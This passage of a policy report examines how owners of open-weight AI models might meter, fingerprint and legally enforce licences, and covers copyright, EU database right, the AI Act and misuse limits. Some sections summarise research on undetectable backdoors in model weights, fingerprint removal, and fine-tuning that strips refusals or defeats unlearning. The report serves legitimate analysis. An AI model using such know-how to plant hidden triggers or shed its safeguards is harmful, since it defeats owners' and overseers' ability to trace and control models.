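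Fingerprints based on a model's internal workings may be harder to remove. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, the attacker knew the whole method except for the owner's secret test inputs. Fine-tuning on substitute inputs made two models look completely unlike their originals on those inputs, but the owner's secret inputs still revealed the connection. *SELF* (2025) compares weights, and attacks that badly damaged a Llama 2 model changed its fingerprint only slightly and failed to make it resemble an unrelated model's. An owner needs access to the suspect model's internals to use these methods.

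The results for all these hardened schemes, and for Xu and Robey's method, come from their own developers. Of the ten schemes in Nasery and colleagues' study, all but Perinucleus were attacked by people who had not developed them. Similar tests might expose weaknesses in the newer schemes.

### Proofs that a mark is hard to remove

A successful test shows only that particular attacks failed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formally defines a mark as removable if some other model of reasonable size gives the same answers on all normal inputs but not on the secret ones. A program that compares two models can determine whether one proposed replacement works, but ruling out every possible replacement requires a proof about the mark itself.

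*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for a watermark that shows up in ordinary text. The last layer of a language model can include a bias for each token, a number that makes the token more or less likely. The owner adds a small secret random number to each bias. To check a text, the owner adds up the secret numbers for the different tokens in it. The total is usually near zero for unrelated text, but grows with the number of different tokens if the marked model wrote the text. A prover could therefore test a host with ordinary questions, and refusing odd queries wouldn't help the host.

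For a vocabulary of n tokens and random numbers of typical size ε, the proof compares two distances:

- Adding the mark moves the biases by about ε√n.
- Removing it requires a move on the order of εn/√(log n).

With 50,000 tokens, removal requires a change about 68 times as large, ignoring constants. Christ and colleagues treat a change this large as ruining the model.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't tell in which direction the owner moved the biases. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only those biases. *OpenMarkX* (2025), an outside platform for testing watermarks, points out that many open models have no biases in the last layer. If the owner adds them, the mark is easy to find and remove because the attacker knows the original values were zero.

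Christ and colleagues tested the method on two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. In their strongest attack, detection fell to 50% only when the quality score had dropped to zero out of 100. But for ε = 0.3, the guarantee requires about 125 different tokens, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

Other research tries to make a mark undetectable, so that a host wouldn't know what to remove. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the first proof of undetectability for readable weights covered only single-layer networks, and that a later one for language models needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to deep networks with readable weights and proves that no test can detect the backdoor, however much computing it uses. A host might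 still destroy an undetectable mark by accident, for example by fine-tuning the model.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, prove that their watermark resists removal and describe a way to track unauthorised sharing. Their proof applies to an attacker who can only query the model, but a host with readable weights can edit them directly.

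## Whether the law backs a licence on weights

Xu and colleagues argue that owners have little recourse against licence breaches unless they can trace their models. But even a perfect fingerprint match shows only which model a host is running. To collect money, the owner also needs a legal right against that host.

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, while copyright and similar rights apply to everyone. Suppose an owner licenses its weights to host A for a fee per query, and A passes a copy to host B, which never agreed to the contract. The owner can sue A for breach of contract. To sue B, it generally needs a right in the weights themselves, such as copyright, and it may not have one.

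In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) consider many of the terms that developers attach to models legally doubtful under American law. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach.

### Copyright in weights

American copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule after the US Copyright Office refused to register a picture that his AI system had generated. A federal appeals court sided with the Office in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Court could still take up the question in another case.

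Thaler's case was about a model's output, but Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. A training program sets the weights, and the developer influences them only indirectly, by choosing the data and the training method. The Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to instructing an artist, which doesn't make the client the author of the painting. A developer's instructions to a training program are at least as general. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and training selects weights for how well they work rather than for anything they express.

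An owner could answer that copyright covers compiled programs, even though a machine produces them. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled code is a translation of source code that a person wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any such code.

A pending case may show how much human direction is enough for copyright. Jason Allen won an art competition with a picture he made by prompting the image generator Midjourney, and is suing the Copyright Office for refusing to register it. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen points out that photographers own their pictures even when chance affects the result. The government replies that his prompts were only ideas and that the system made the expressive choices. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported that the court had not ruled by early July. A win for Allen would help owners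 of weights only somewhat, because he could look at each picture and revise his prompt, while no developer judges billions of weights one by one.

Owners might instead call the weights a compilation of the training data. American law protects a compilation if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, which rules out an ordinary telephone directory. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically collecting and filtering much of the internet qualifies. Even if a dataset qualified, the weights hardly resemble it.

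A developer that wrote its own training texts could claim copyright in passages the model had memorised. It would then be arguing that models contain copies of their training data, which AI companies usually deny when authors sue them. Courts disagree on this. A British court found, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion don't store the original images, according to the International Bar Association's *Courts weigh in on clash with creatives over copyright*. A Munich court took the opposite view of song lyrics in OpenAI's models, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* explains. In July 2026 a Munich court also ruled against the music generator Suno and compared its model to a compressed file such as a JPEG or MP3, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).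 *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US statute doesn't settle the matter. The Munich reasoning could give a developer rights in its own memorised texts, but it also gives other authors the same rights against the developer.

EU law has no special right in an AI system as a whole, so lawyers look at each component separately. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that copyright covers original program code but not an abstract architecture. Copyright in the code does little to protect the weights, because a host can run them with someone else's code. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, doubts that copyright covers the weights themselves, because nobody writes them individually and each one is an instruction that can take only one form, a particular number. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for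 Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of its first LLaMA model. It had given the model to selected researchers, and someone had leaked the weights. An American website that removes material after such a notice avoids liability for it, so it has a good reason to comply even if the claim is wrong. If the person who posted the material objects, the site can put it back after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. According to Henderson and Lemley, recipients began to contest the notices and Meta gave up as copies spread. No court decided whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

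### The European database right

The EU also protects databases that took a substantial investment to make, even if they involved no creativity. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of the contents. Unlike a contract, this right would apply to host B.

Sousa e Silva considers it a strong candidate for weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) makes a similar case, describing a model as a collection of numbers that a user can retrieve independently, and extends the argument to fine-tuned weights. However, *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, concludes that a trained model isn't a database in the required sense.

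Two requirements make the claim difficult. The items in a database must be independent, which EU courts take to mean that each keeps some value when separated from the rest. A single weight isn't useful without the others, unlike one day's temperature in a weather archive. The investment must also go into obtaining existing data, not creating new data. In 2004 the EU's highest court refused to protect the British Horseracing Board's lists of runners because the Board's investment had gone into organising the races. Training arguably creates the weights rather than obtaining them, although an owner could argue that it extracts patterns already present in the training data.

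The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, unless the EU has an agreement with their country. Black Forest Labs in Germany or Mistral in France could try to claim it for their models, but Moonshot in China ordinarily couldn't, even against a Paris company that hosts its model.

### Trade secrets and unfair competition

Dreyfus recommends trade secrecy as the main protection for a model's weights. Trade secrecy requires the owner to control access, impose confidentiality and take organisational precautions. An owner that lets anyone download the weights gives up that protection, even if everyone has to accept a licence first. The training data, training logs and unused fingerprints can stay secret, but keeping them secret doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the weights.

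OML 1.0 delivers the weights only to hosts that have signed an agreement. If those hosts also promised confidentiality, the weights might remain a trade secret, and the owner could sue someone who knowingly obtained a leaked copy.

In China, an owner may be able to rely on unfair competition law. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, trained a model to turn users' photos and videos into cartoon characters, using characters that artists drew for the training data. It sued Yiruike, the company behind the rival app B612, after Yiruike introduced a similar effect. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025).

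The court didn't find copyright infringement, but it reasoned that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects the commercial advantage Douyin gained from the model's architecture and parameters, in which it had invested heavily. Yiruike had used them without permission, which the court said violated the business ethics of the field. This is the most useful ruling so far for an owner facing someone like host B, because the court didn't require a contract between the two companies.

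The Beijing ruling may be less useful for open weights, because Douyin used the model in its own app, while the owner of open weights invites others to copy them. A host could argue that competing with a freely available model is fair. The owner would reply that it had invited only those who accepted its fee. The court didn't have to decide that question.

American law gives less room for this approach. Henderson and Lemley explain that copyright law broadly displaces state-law claims, including unfair competition, that amount to a complaint about copying. Computer-crime law doesn't help either, because someone who downloads a model has access to all of it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, that law has covered access to areas closed to the user, not misuse of material the user may already access.

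### Contracts and people who never agreed

Most American courts treat a click on "I agree" as a contract if the site made the terms easy to notice. Downloading Llama or Stable Diffusion from their official pages requires such a click, but Henderson and Lemley found Stable Diffusion on another site that showed no terms. A court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data for collecting data from Facebook and Instagram because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in. Someone who downloads weights from an unofficial page could make a similar argument.

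If A's contract forbids sharing the weights, the owner can sue A for giving them to B. If the contract allows sharing, as many licences for open weights do, A may not have broken it. The owner could require A to make every recipient sign the same terms, but if A forgot, the owner would still have a contract only with A. Cooley advises companies to check the licensing history of weights they obtain through an intermediary. Checking protects a company from surprises, but failing to check doesn't give the owner a claim against it.

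American courts sometimes enforce restrictions on a product against later buyers. Those cases generally involve a physical object or software. Henderson and Lemley point out that with models, there may be no property to which such a restriction could attach.

### When US copyright law displaces a contract

Even a clear agreement between the owner and A may be unenforceable in the United States. State law governs contracts, and federal copyright law displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This rule, called preemption, can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to control facts or ideas that Congress left free for everyone.

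Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer of a telephone directory on disc broke a licence that barred commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, enforced the licence because a contract binds only its parties and so isn't equivalent to a right against everyone. Several other appeals courts have followed it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, was stricter in 2022, when the song-lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court dismissed its contract claim because it amounted to a claim about copying.

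A promise to pay usually survives, even in courts that otherwise apply preemption strictly, because copyright law doesn't itself entitle anyone to a contractual payment. This helps an owner that meters its weights more than one that only forbids certain uses:

| Term in the licence | How it would probably fare in an American court |
| --- | --- |
| Pay a fee for each query | Well, if the customer clearly agreed to it |
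| Report the number of queries | Fairly well, since copyright gives no right to such reports |
| Don't use the model for harmful purposes | Better than limits on competition |
| Don't use the model commercially | Well in some courts and badly in others |
| Don't train a competing model | Badly, except perhaps where courts follow *ProCD* |

The entry on reporting is an inference from how courts have treated other terms. Henderson and Lemley discuss the other four entries. A ban on competing models may also conflict with antitrust law, and with a doctrine that stops copyright owners from using a licence to control more than their work. One court applied that doctrine to a licence that barred the customer from developing competing software for 99 years.

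In May 2024, Judge William Alsup in California proposed a broader kind of preemption when he dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. He found that X was trying to build a private copyright system over material that mostly belonged to its users. He counted X's wish to be paid against the company, so under his approach even a usage fee might be at risk. But he distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. Moonshot's proposed agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be contracts of that kind, and so harder to challenge than terms that thousands of people accept by clicking.

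Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies avoid such lawsuits partly because they collect training data from other people's websites. If a company won a broad ruling in favour of online terms, those websites could use the ruling against its own data collection. This concern should matter less when a host has not paid its bill, because the owner can sue for the agreed fees without asking the court to enforce every website's terms.

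Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a lawsuit over a negotiated data licence. The legal-data company Fastcase licensed its database to Alexi and later sued, claiming that Alexi had broken limits on its use by building a public AI research service with the data. Alexi reportedly denied wrongdoing before the suit. An owner of weights could have a similar dispute with a customer who had a licence for internal use but began to sell access.

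### Conditions and promises

If copyright covers the weights, the owner's claim depends on whether the licence words a term as a condition or a promise. A condition limits the permission to copy, so someone who ignores it may infringe copyright. A promise is a separate duty, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model trains. The software's licence let people copy and change the files if they kept the authors' names and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without meeting these requirements. A federal appeals court held that the requirements were conditions of the licence, so Robert Jacobsen, who ran the project, could sue for copyright infringement even though the software was free. Moonshot's requirement to display "Kimi K3" is fairly similar.

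*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) shows the limits of this approach. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that players who used it broke a promise but didn't infringe copyright. A licence condition has to be connected to copying or another act that copyright reserves to the owner, and using the program involved no such act.

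The Ninth Circuit suggested in a footnote that payment differs from other licence terms. Someone who keeps using a work without paying arguably infringes copyright, because payment is closely tied to every commercial licence. A licence could therefore let the customer run the weights only while paying the fees.

A duty to report is harder to turn into a condition. A host that pays in full but sends its figures late hasn't made an unauthorised copy. Granting permission only for reported queries may not help, because a server typically loads the weights into memory once and then answers many queries, so an unreported query may not involve a new copy. Under the reasoning in *MDY*, the reporting duty would probably be a promise.

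All this assumes that the customer needs permission to copy the weights. If nobody owns copyright in them, the licensor has no permission to withdraw, and the condition works only as part of a contract. This is why people still debate whether standard open-source licences can govern weights at all, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports.

### Breaking a technical measure

Film studios can sue people who break the encryption on a disc even if those people never distribute the film. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute has one rule for access controls, such as passwords and encryption, and another for measures that limit copying or other protected uses. The first forbids both breaking the controls and supplying tools to break them, while the second forbids only supplying the tools. Both rules apply only if copyright protects the work and the measure effectively restricts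 access or use.

The methods in this report would fare very differently:

| Measure | What it restricts | Would section 1201 apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprint | Nothing; it only identifies the model | No |
| Message that reports the number of images | Nothing; it only counts | No |
| Permission check beside readable weights | One program that runs the weights | Probably not |
| Encrypted weights with a controlled key | Reading and running the weights | Yes, if copyright protects the weights |

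A 2004 federal appeals court ruling on printer cartridges gives reason to doubt that the law protects a removable permission check. Lexmark's printers ran an electronic check that blocked other companies' cartridges, and Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the printer's software. The court disagreed because any buyer could read that software directly from the printer's memory. Someone with readable weights can likewise open the files without using the owner's wrapper.

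Owners could also argue that a model's trained refusals are a technical measure. Henderson and Lemley think this argument would fail, partly because users sometimes get past refusals by accident. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing such safeguards isn't circumvention under section 1201.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive also protects only effective measures, such as encryption or copy controls, but it covers measures that guard a database right as well as copyright. A European owner that successfully claimed a database right in the weights could therefore use the directive without owning copyright in them. Its fingerprints and counters still wouldn't qualify, because they don't restrict anyone.

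### Removing information about ownership

Section 1202 of the US statute prohibits removing copyright management information, such as the owner's name, the licence terms, or a number that refers to them. According to the complaint in *Beaulier v Microsoft* (2026), the information must also belong to a protected work, and whoever removes it must know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or hide infringement.

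An ordinary fingerprint is a poor candidate because a response such as "walnut" doesn't name an owner or state any terms. The statute covers information that accompanies copies of a work, and owners keep fingerprints secret so that hosts can't remove them. An owner could instead plant a public query whose response gives its name and the licence terms, but a host could easily find and remove it.

A firm that erases a fingerprint by accident while fine-tuning lacks the required knowledge. A host that filters the fingerprint's response out of its answers may not have removed anything, because the fingerprint is still in the weights. If copyright covers the weights, an owner would have a simpler case against someone who deleted the licence file and uploaded the model under another name.

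### What a match would have to prove

To claim unpaid fees from A, an owner needs evidence, beyond a resemblance between two models, that the answers came from A's service, that an unrelated model would rarely give them, and that the owner chose the fingerprints beforehand. The owner must also show that A's reports omitted the queries and that no other agreement covered them, as one did in the Cursor dispute.

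An American civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a low error rate alone isn't enough to show that. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 hosts, ten of which secretly run its model. If the test catches all ten but wrongly matches 0.4% of the other 990, about four innocent hosts will match. An accusation based only on a match would then be right about ten times in 14. With an error rate of one in a million, even 1,000 tests would be very unlikely to produce a false match.

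American federal judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence. They consider, among other things, whether others can test the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists accept it. Zhu and colleagues' lineage test has an exact error rate, which gives it an advantage over the similarity scores in the Huawei and Upstage disputes. An owner relying on planted fingerprints would have to defend the assumptions behind their error rate, such as the secrecy of the responses.

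In an American case, if a match makes the claim plausible, the owner can usually demand the host's logs and files before trial, and then use the weights themselves for a direct comparison. European courts generally order much less disclosure. EU law makes it easier for owners of intellectual property to obtain evidence, but an owner without copyright or a database right can't rely on those rules.

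The Beijing court was able to compare both models, and found their architectures and the data in their convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) nearly identical. Yiruike didn't offer evidence of substantial differences. Because the similarity was so strong, the court held Yiruike's failure to explain it against the company. A few secret answers from a chatbot would give a court much less to compare, and American and European courts don't appear to have ruled on such evidence.

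### Damages and collateral

An owner that sues for breach of contract can usually recover what it would have earned if the customer had kept the agreement. A FLUX customer that made 250,000 images but reported 150,000 would owe the unpaid $1,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a claim of that size isn't worth bringing unless the contract makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

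Copyright offers more, because an owner can claim its losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages. These are usually $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a million unauthorised queries to one model wouldn't multiply them. The owner must also generally have registered the work before the infringement began. The Copyright Office refuses to register works without a human author, so an owner might face the dispute over authorship before it could claim statutory damages.

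A deposit avoids some of this, because the platform already holds the money and the host has to sue to get it back. But American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they refuse to enforce one meant mainly as a punishment. A deposit large enough to deter cheating may fail that test. In the earlier example, when only one fingerprint in 20 worked, it took $22,600 of collateral to deter a host from hiding $5,000 in fees. A host that lost the full amount could argue that it was paying four and a half times the loss.

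The owner could answer that unreported use is hard to measure and that $5,000 is only the part it can prove. That argument would be stronger if the contract explained how the parties chose the sum. Deducting the estimated fees, interest and the cost of the audit would be safer, but would deter less when most cheating goes unnoticed.

### Owners and hosts in different countries

Copyright and database rights apply country by country. If host B runs the weights in the United States, a German owner's database right doesn't cover that use, and a Beijing judgment about unfair competition doesn't bind an American court. A host that expects to be sued can choose the location of its servers accordingly.

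A company that licenses its own model couldn't get round this by relying on the Suno case, in which the Munich court judged copying that had taken place in the United States. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that this route is open only to collecting societies, which manage rights for many authors.

Contracts are easier to enforce abroad. The owner and the host can agree in advance on the governing law and on arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute. More than 170 countries have joined a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. The United States and China have no comparable treaty for each other's court judgments. For a licence between Moonshot and an American cloud company, an arbitration clause could therefore be worth more than a favourable ruling in China.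 The clause still wouldn't bind a host that had obtained the weights from someone else and signed nothing.

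## What metering costs users, and whether it limits misuse

Besides paying the fee, a host that agrees to metering may reveal what its customers ask through its reports, and its right to use the model may depend on a platform that can refuse permission or fail. The owner may hope that metering also keeps the model away from dangerous users.

### What the platform learns

Cheng and colleagues present OML as a way for a hospital to run a diagnostic model on patient data locally and still pay the developer. But in their detailed protocol for OML 1.0, the host sends each query to the platform before answering it, so the patient data would leave the hospital. Their comparison of designs marks fingerprinting as private only when the owner doesn't charge for use. Another table has "No" under user data privacy.

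In a shorter description in the paper, the platform logs only a commitment to each query, such as a hash. A hash hides long and unusual text well but doesn't hide a query that someone can guess. Suppose a pharmacy's software always asks whether a patient can take one drug with another. With 2,000 drugs, there are about two million possible queries. The platform could hash them all on a laptop within seconds and look for matches in its log. Identical queries also have identical hashes, so the platform can see which ones recur.

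The host can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each query before hashing it. The platform then can't find a fingerprint query in the log by itself. After the reporting deadline, it has to name the query and ask the host for the matching entry and its random number. A host that hid the query has no matching entry to supply. Cheng and colleagues don't describe this step, but it would fit their protocol, which already assumes that the host learns each fingerprint after the platform has checked it.

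A monthly count, like the one FLUX customers send, does not reveal the content of queries. It is also very hard to check from outside, because an auditor can prove it false only by sending more queries than the host reported for all its customers combined. Any other check requires inspecting the host's logs, which may expose customers' queries to the auditor unless the host removes the text first.

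| The platform receives | What it learns | What it can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full query | Text, time and number of queries | Whether the host reported a probe, and how long each reported query was |
| A plain hash | Time and number, repeated queries, and any text it can guess | Whether the host reported a probe |
| A hash with a secret random number | Time and number | Whether the host reported a probe, if the host has to open the entry |
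| A monthly count | Number | Very little without the host's records |

The platform can't check a token-based bill even with the full query, because it doesn't see the answer. In the earlier DeepSeek example, output made up $1,980 of the $3,300 charge. The host would have to report the length of each answer separately, and a prover could confirm that length only for queries it sent itself.

How much privacy users lose when queries are logged depends on who runs the model. Customers of a public chatbot already show their queries to the host, so the platform is one more reader. A bank that runs the model on its own premises would be showing its queries to an outsider for the first time. The bank would also gain little from the log, because provers can't reach its model and so can't use the log to check anything. For such private use, a monthly count of queries is about as reliable as a log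 of hashes and reveals less.

### When the platform refuses, fails or closes

Customers of a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

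A host with readable weights has a working model, but under OML 1.0 it needs the platform's tokens to use that model legally. If the platform refuses a token, the host can either turn the customer away or answer anyway and risk losing its collateral.

An outage that keeps queries out of the log can also make an honest host look dishonest. A host that serves ten million queries a year would have about 27,000 unlogged queries after a one-day outage. If the platform sends 100 probes at random times during the year, there is a 24% chance that at least one is among them. Batch reporting solves this if the outage ends before the reporting deadline. For longer outages, the licence would need to accept late reports.

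If the platform closes for good, the weights keep working but nobody can issue tokens or accept fees. The host might then be unable to use the model lawfully or easily recover its deposit. A careful host would ask for a clause that makes the licence permanent if this happens, and for a date on which the deposit is returned automatically. Encrypted weights in trusted hardware are riskier in this respect, since a host that can't get the key can't run the model at all.

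### Whether a metered model is open

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and change it, and to share it. Requiring a permission token for each query or a fee for each use conflicts with this. A developer may sell copies of open-source software, but can't stop the buyer from giving copies away or make the recipients pay.

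The definition for software also forbids discrimination against particular people, groups or fields of activity. Kimi K3's extra requirement for large hosts would violate that rule, even though it doesn't affect most users.

The Free Software Foundation objects to DRM on principle. It holds that people should control the programs on their own computers, whereas DRM makes a person's computer enforce someone else's rules. A well-known dispute concerned TiVo, a video recorder that used the Linux operating system. Customers could get the source code and change it, but the recorder would not run their changed versions. The foundation responded in 2007 with version 3 of its General Public License, which requires makers of such consumer products to supply whatever people need to install modified code.

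Anyone with the weights of an OML 1.0 model can change them and run the result, whereas TiVo blocked modified software from running on its recorders. A supporter of free software would still object to the compulsory reports, and might also object to the fingerprints, because they are functions hidden in the user's copy for the owner's benefit.

Cheng and colleagues reply that the realistic alternative to metered weights is often a closed model. They point out that companies published influential early models, such as BERT and the first versions of GPT, but that many became more secretive as AI grew more commercially valuable. Charging for readable weights gives users more access if the owner would otherwise sell only API access, but it only restricts them if the owner would otherwise have chosen the MIT licence.

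It's hard to know which of these would have happened. Moonshot kept publishing weights after it tightened its terms, which is consistent with the funding argument, but DeepSeek still publishes its weights without charging for them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the related claim that open-weight models discourage investment in the most advanced models, arguing that the claim rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. If that is right, owners have less need for usage fees to justify publishing their weights.

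A time limit on restrictions could satisfy some people on both sides. Under the Business Source License, which several software companies use, a program starts with restrictions on commercial use and becomes open source after at most four years. An owner of weights could set a much shorter limit, because a model may lose most of its commercial value within a year.

### The EU exemption for open-source models

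In the EU, charging for a model can also change the developer's legal duties. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to do five things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere
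- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first three duties if they publish the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this openness already serves the purpose of the documentation duties. It doesn't necessarily reveal what the training data contained, so the last two duties still apply.

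The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Kimi K3 may well exceed that threshold. If it does, Moonshot would have all five duties, and further ones on safety, whatever its licence allowed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still described the exemption and this exception the same way in April 2026.

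The European Commission's guidelines leave hardly any room for metering smaller models. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. Non-commercial licences, thresholds based on the number of users and separate commercial licences all disqualify a model. The Commission also considers a model monetised if the provider allows free academic use but charges businesses, or requires customers to buy support before they can get the model. Optional paid services are acceptable. *Recital 103* of the Act, on which this part of the guidelines relies, adds that putting a model in an open repository isn't in itself monetisation.

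The likely results for the licences discussed earlier, leaving systemic risk aside, are as follows:

| Arrangement | Does the licence qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro: MIT licence and an optional paid API | Yes |
| Kimi K2: large products must display its name | Arguably, since a licence may require attribution |
| Kimi K3: large hosts need a separate agreement | No |
| Llama: companies with over 700 million users need a separate licence | No |
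| FLUX dev: businesses pay | No |
| OML 1.0: hosts sign, deposit collateral and pay per query | No |

These entries apply the guidelines to each licence and aren't rulings by the Commission. Guidelines of this kind also don't bind the courts.

If people must let someone process their personal data to use a model, the guidelines treat that like payment, unless the processing serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A model could therefore lose its exemption if a platform received full queries, even if the platform charged nothing.

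Conditions meant to prevent harm are treated more leniently than fees. A provider may verify users for safety reasons if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

An owner that loses the exemption can still sell its model, but it has to prepare more documents and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. These requirements might deter a small laboratory, but a company that licenses weights to large hosts probably has to give them much of this information anyway.

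### Payment afterwards and permission beforehand

Cheng and colleagues distinguish between enforcing payment and preventing harm. Payment can be enforced afterwards, because a host that hid $5,000 in fees can pay them later with interest, leaving the owner hardly worse off. Preventing harm requires the owner's authorisation before the model answers.

Anyone who holds readable weights can remove a check that runs before the model answers, so the licence can only be enforced after a violation. Cheng and colleagues credit OML 1.0 with "accountable loyalty" in their main text, but their appendix says, more accurately, that it doesn't address loyalty. A deposit deters a business that wants to keep its money and its licence, but someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to have paid a deposit or obtained a licence.

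The platform could refuse tokens for dangerous queries, but it would have to read every query in full. With batch reporting, the host might answer a query before the platform reads it.

For loyalty, the appendix draws on research into safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One method teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Another makes the model's internal representation of harmful material resemble noise, and a third simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to resist it. These safeguards would apply equally to all users, so the owner still couldn't approve one user's request and reject another's.

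Safeguards trained into a model's weights don't yet work well enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove a model's refusals. Researchers have also used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open weights, which makes the framework's frank account of their risks more credible.

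### Users whom metering doesn't reach

Someone who runs a model privately sends no reports, and provers have no service to test. Tse and colleagues describe how this can spread a danger well beyond experts. A professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered version, which ordinary users then download and run without special skill.

The largest models are partly an exception, because most people have to use a host to run a model the size of Kimi K3, and the host can check who its customers are and look for abuse. Tse and colleagues therefore think the danger from the most advanced open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Such a group could rent processors and load the weights itself, and the company renting them out wouldn't necessarily know which model was running on them.

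A metering contract could help a little to limit misuse. The owner learns from it which hosts offer its model, and could use it to require them to check customers and report serious incidents. But the protection would come from the hosts' own checks, which an owner could ask for without charging a fee.

### Monitoring after release

Tse and colleagues find that developers cannot observe a model from a central point once people have downloaded it. Watermarks and fingerprints can help identify copies, but they are harder to maintain in open weights than in a model behind an API. The framework calls monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped".

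It recommends that developers gather information indirectly. They can watch for abuse of similar hosted models, which may suggest how people misuse downloaded ones. They can also examine altered versions that appear on public sites and share warnings about incidents. These methods might reveal a new kind of misuse, but they don't show how many people are doing it or who they are.

### Where control remains possible

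An owner has the most control before it publishes anything. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable safeguards available, because fine-tuning can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. In the studies they cite, filtering didn't harm performance on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

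An owner can also release a model in stages. Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. The owner can stop the release at any stage until it publishes the weights.

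After that, Tse and colleagues see the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining points of control. Hugging Face can remove an altered model or ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, but it can't delete copies people already have.

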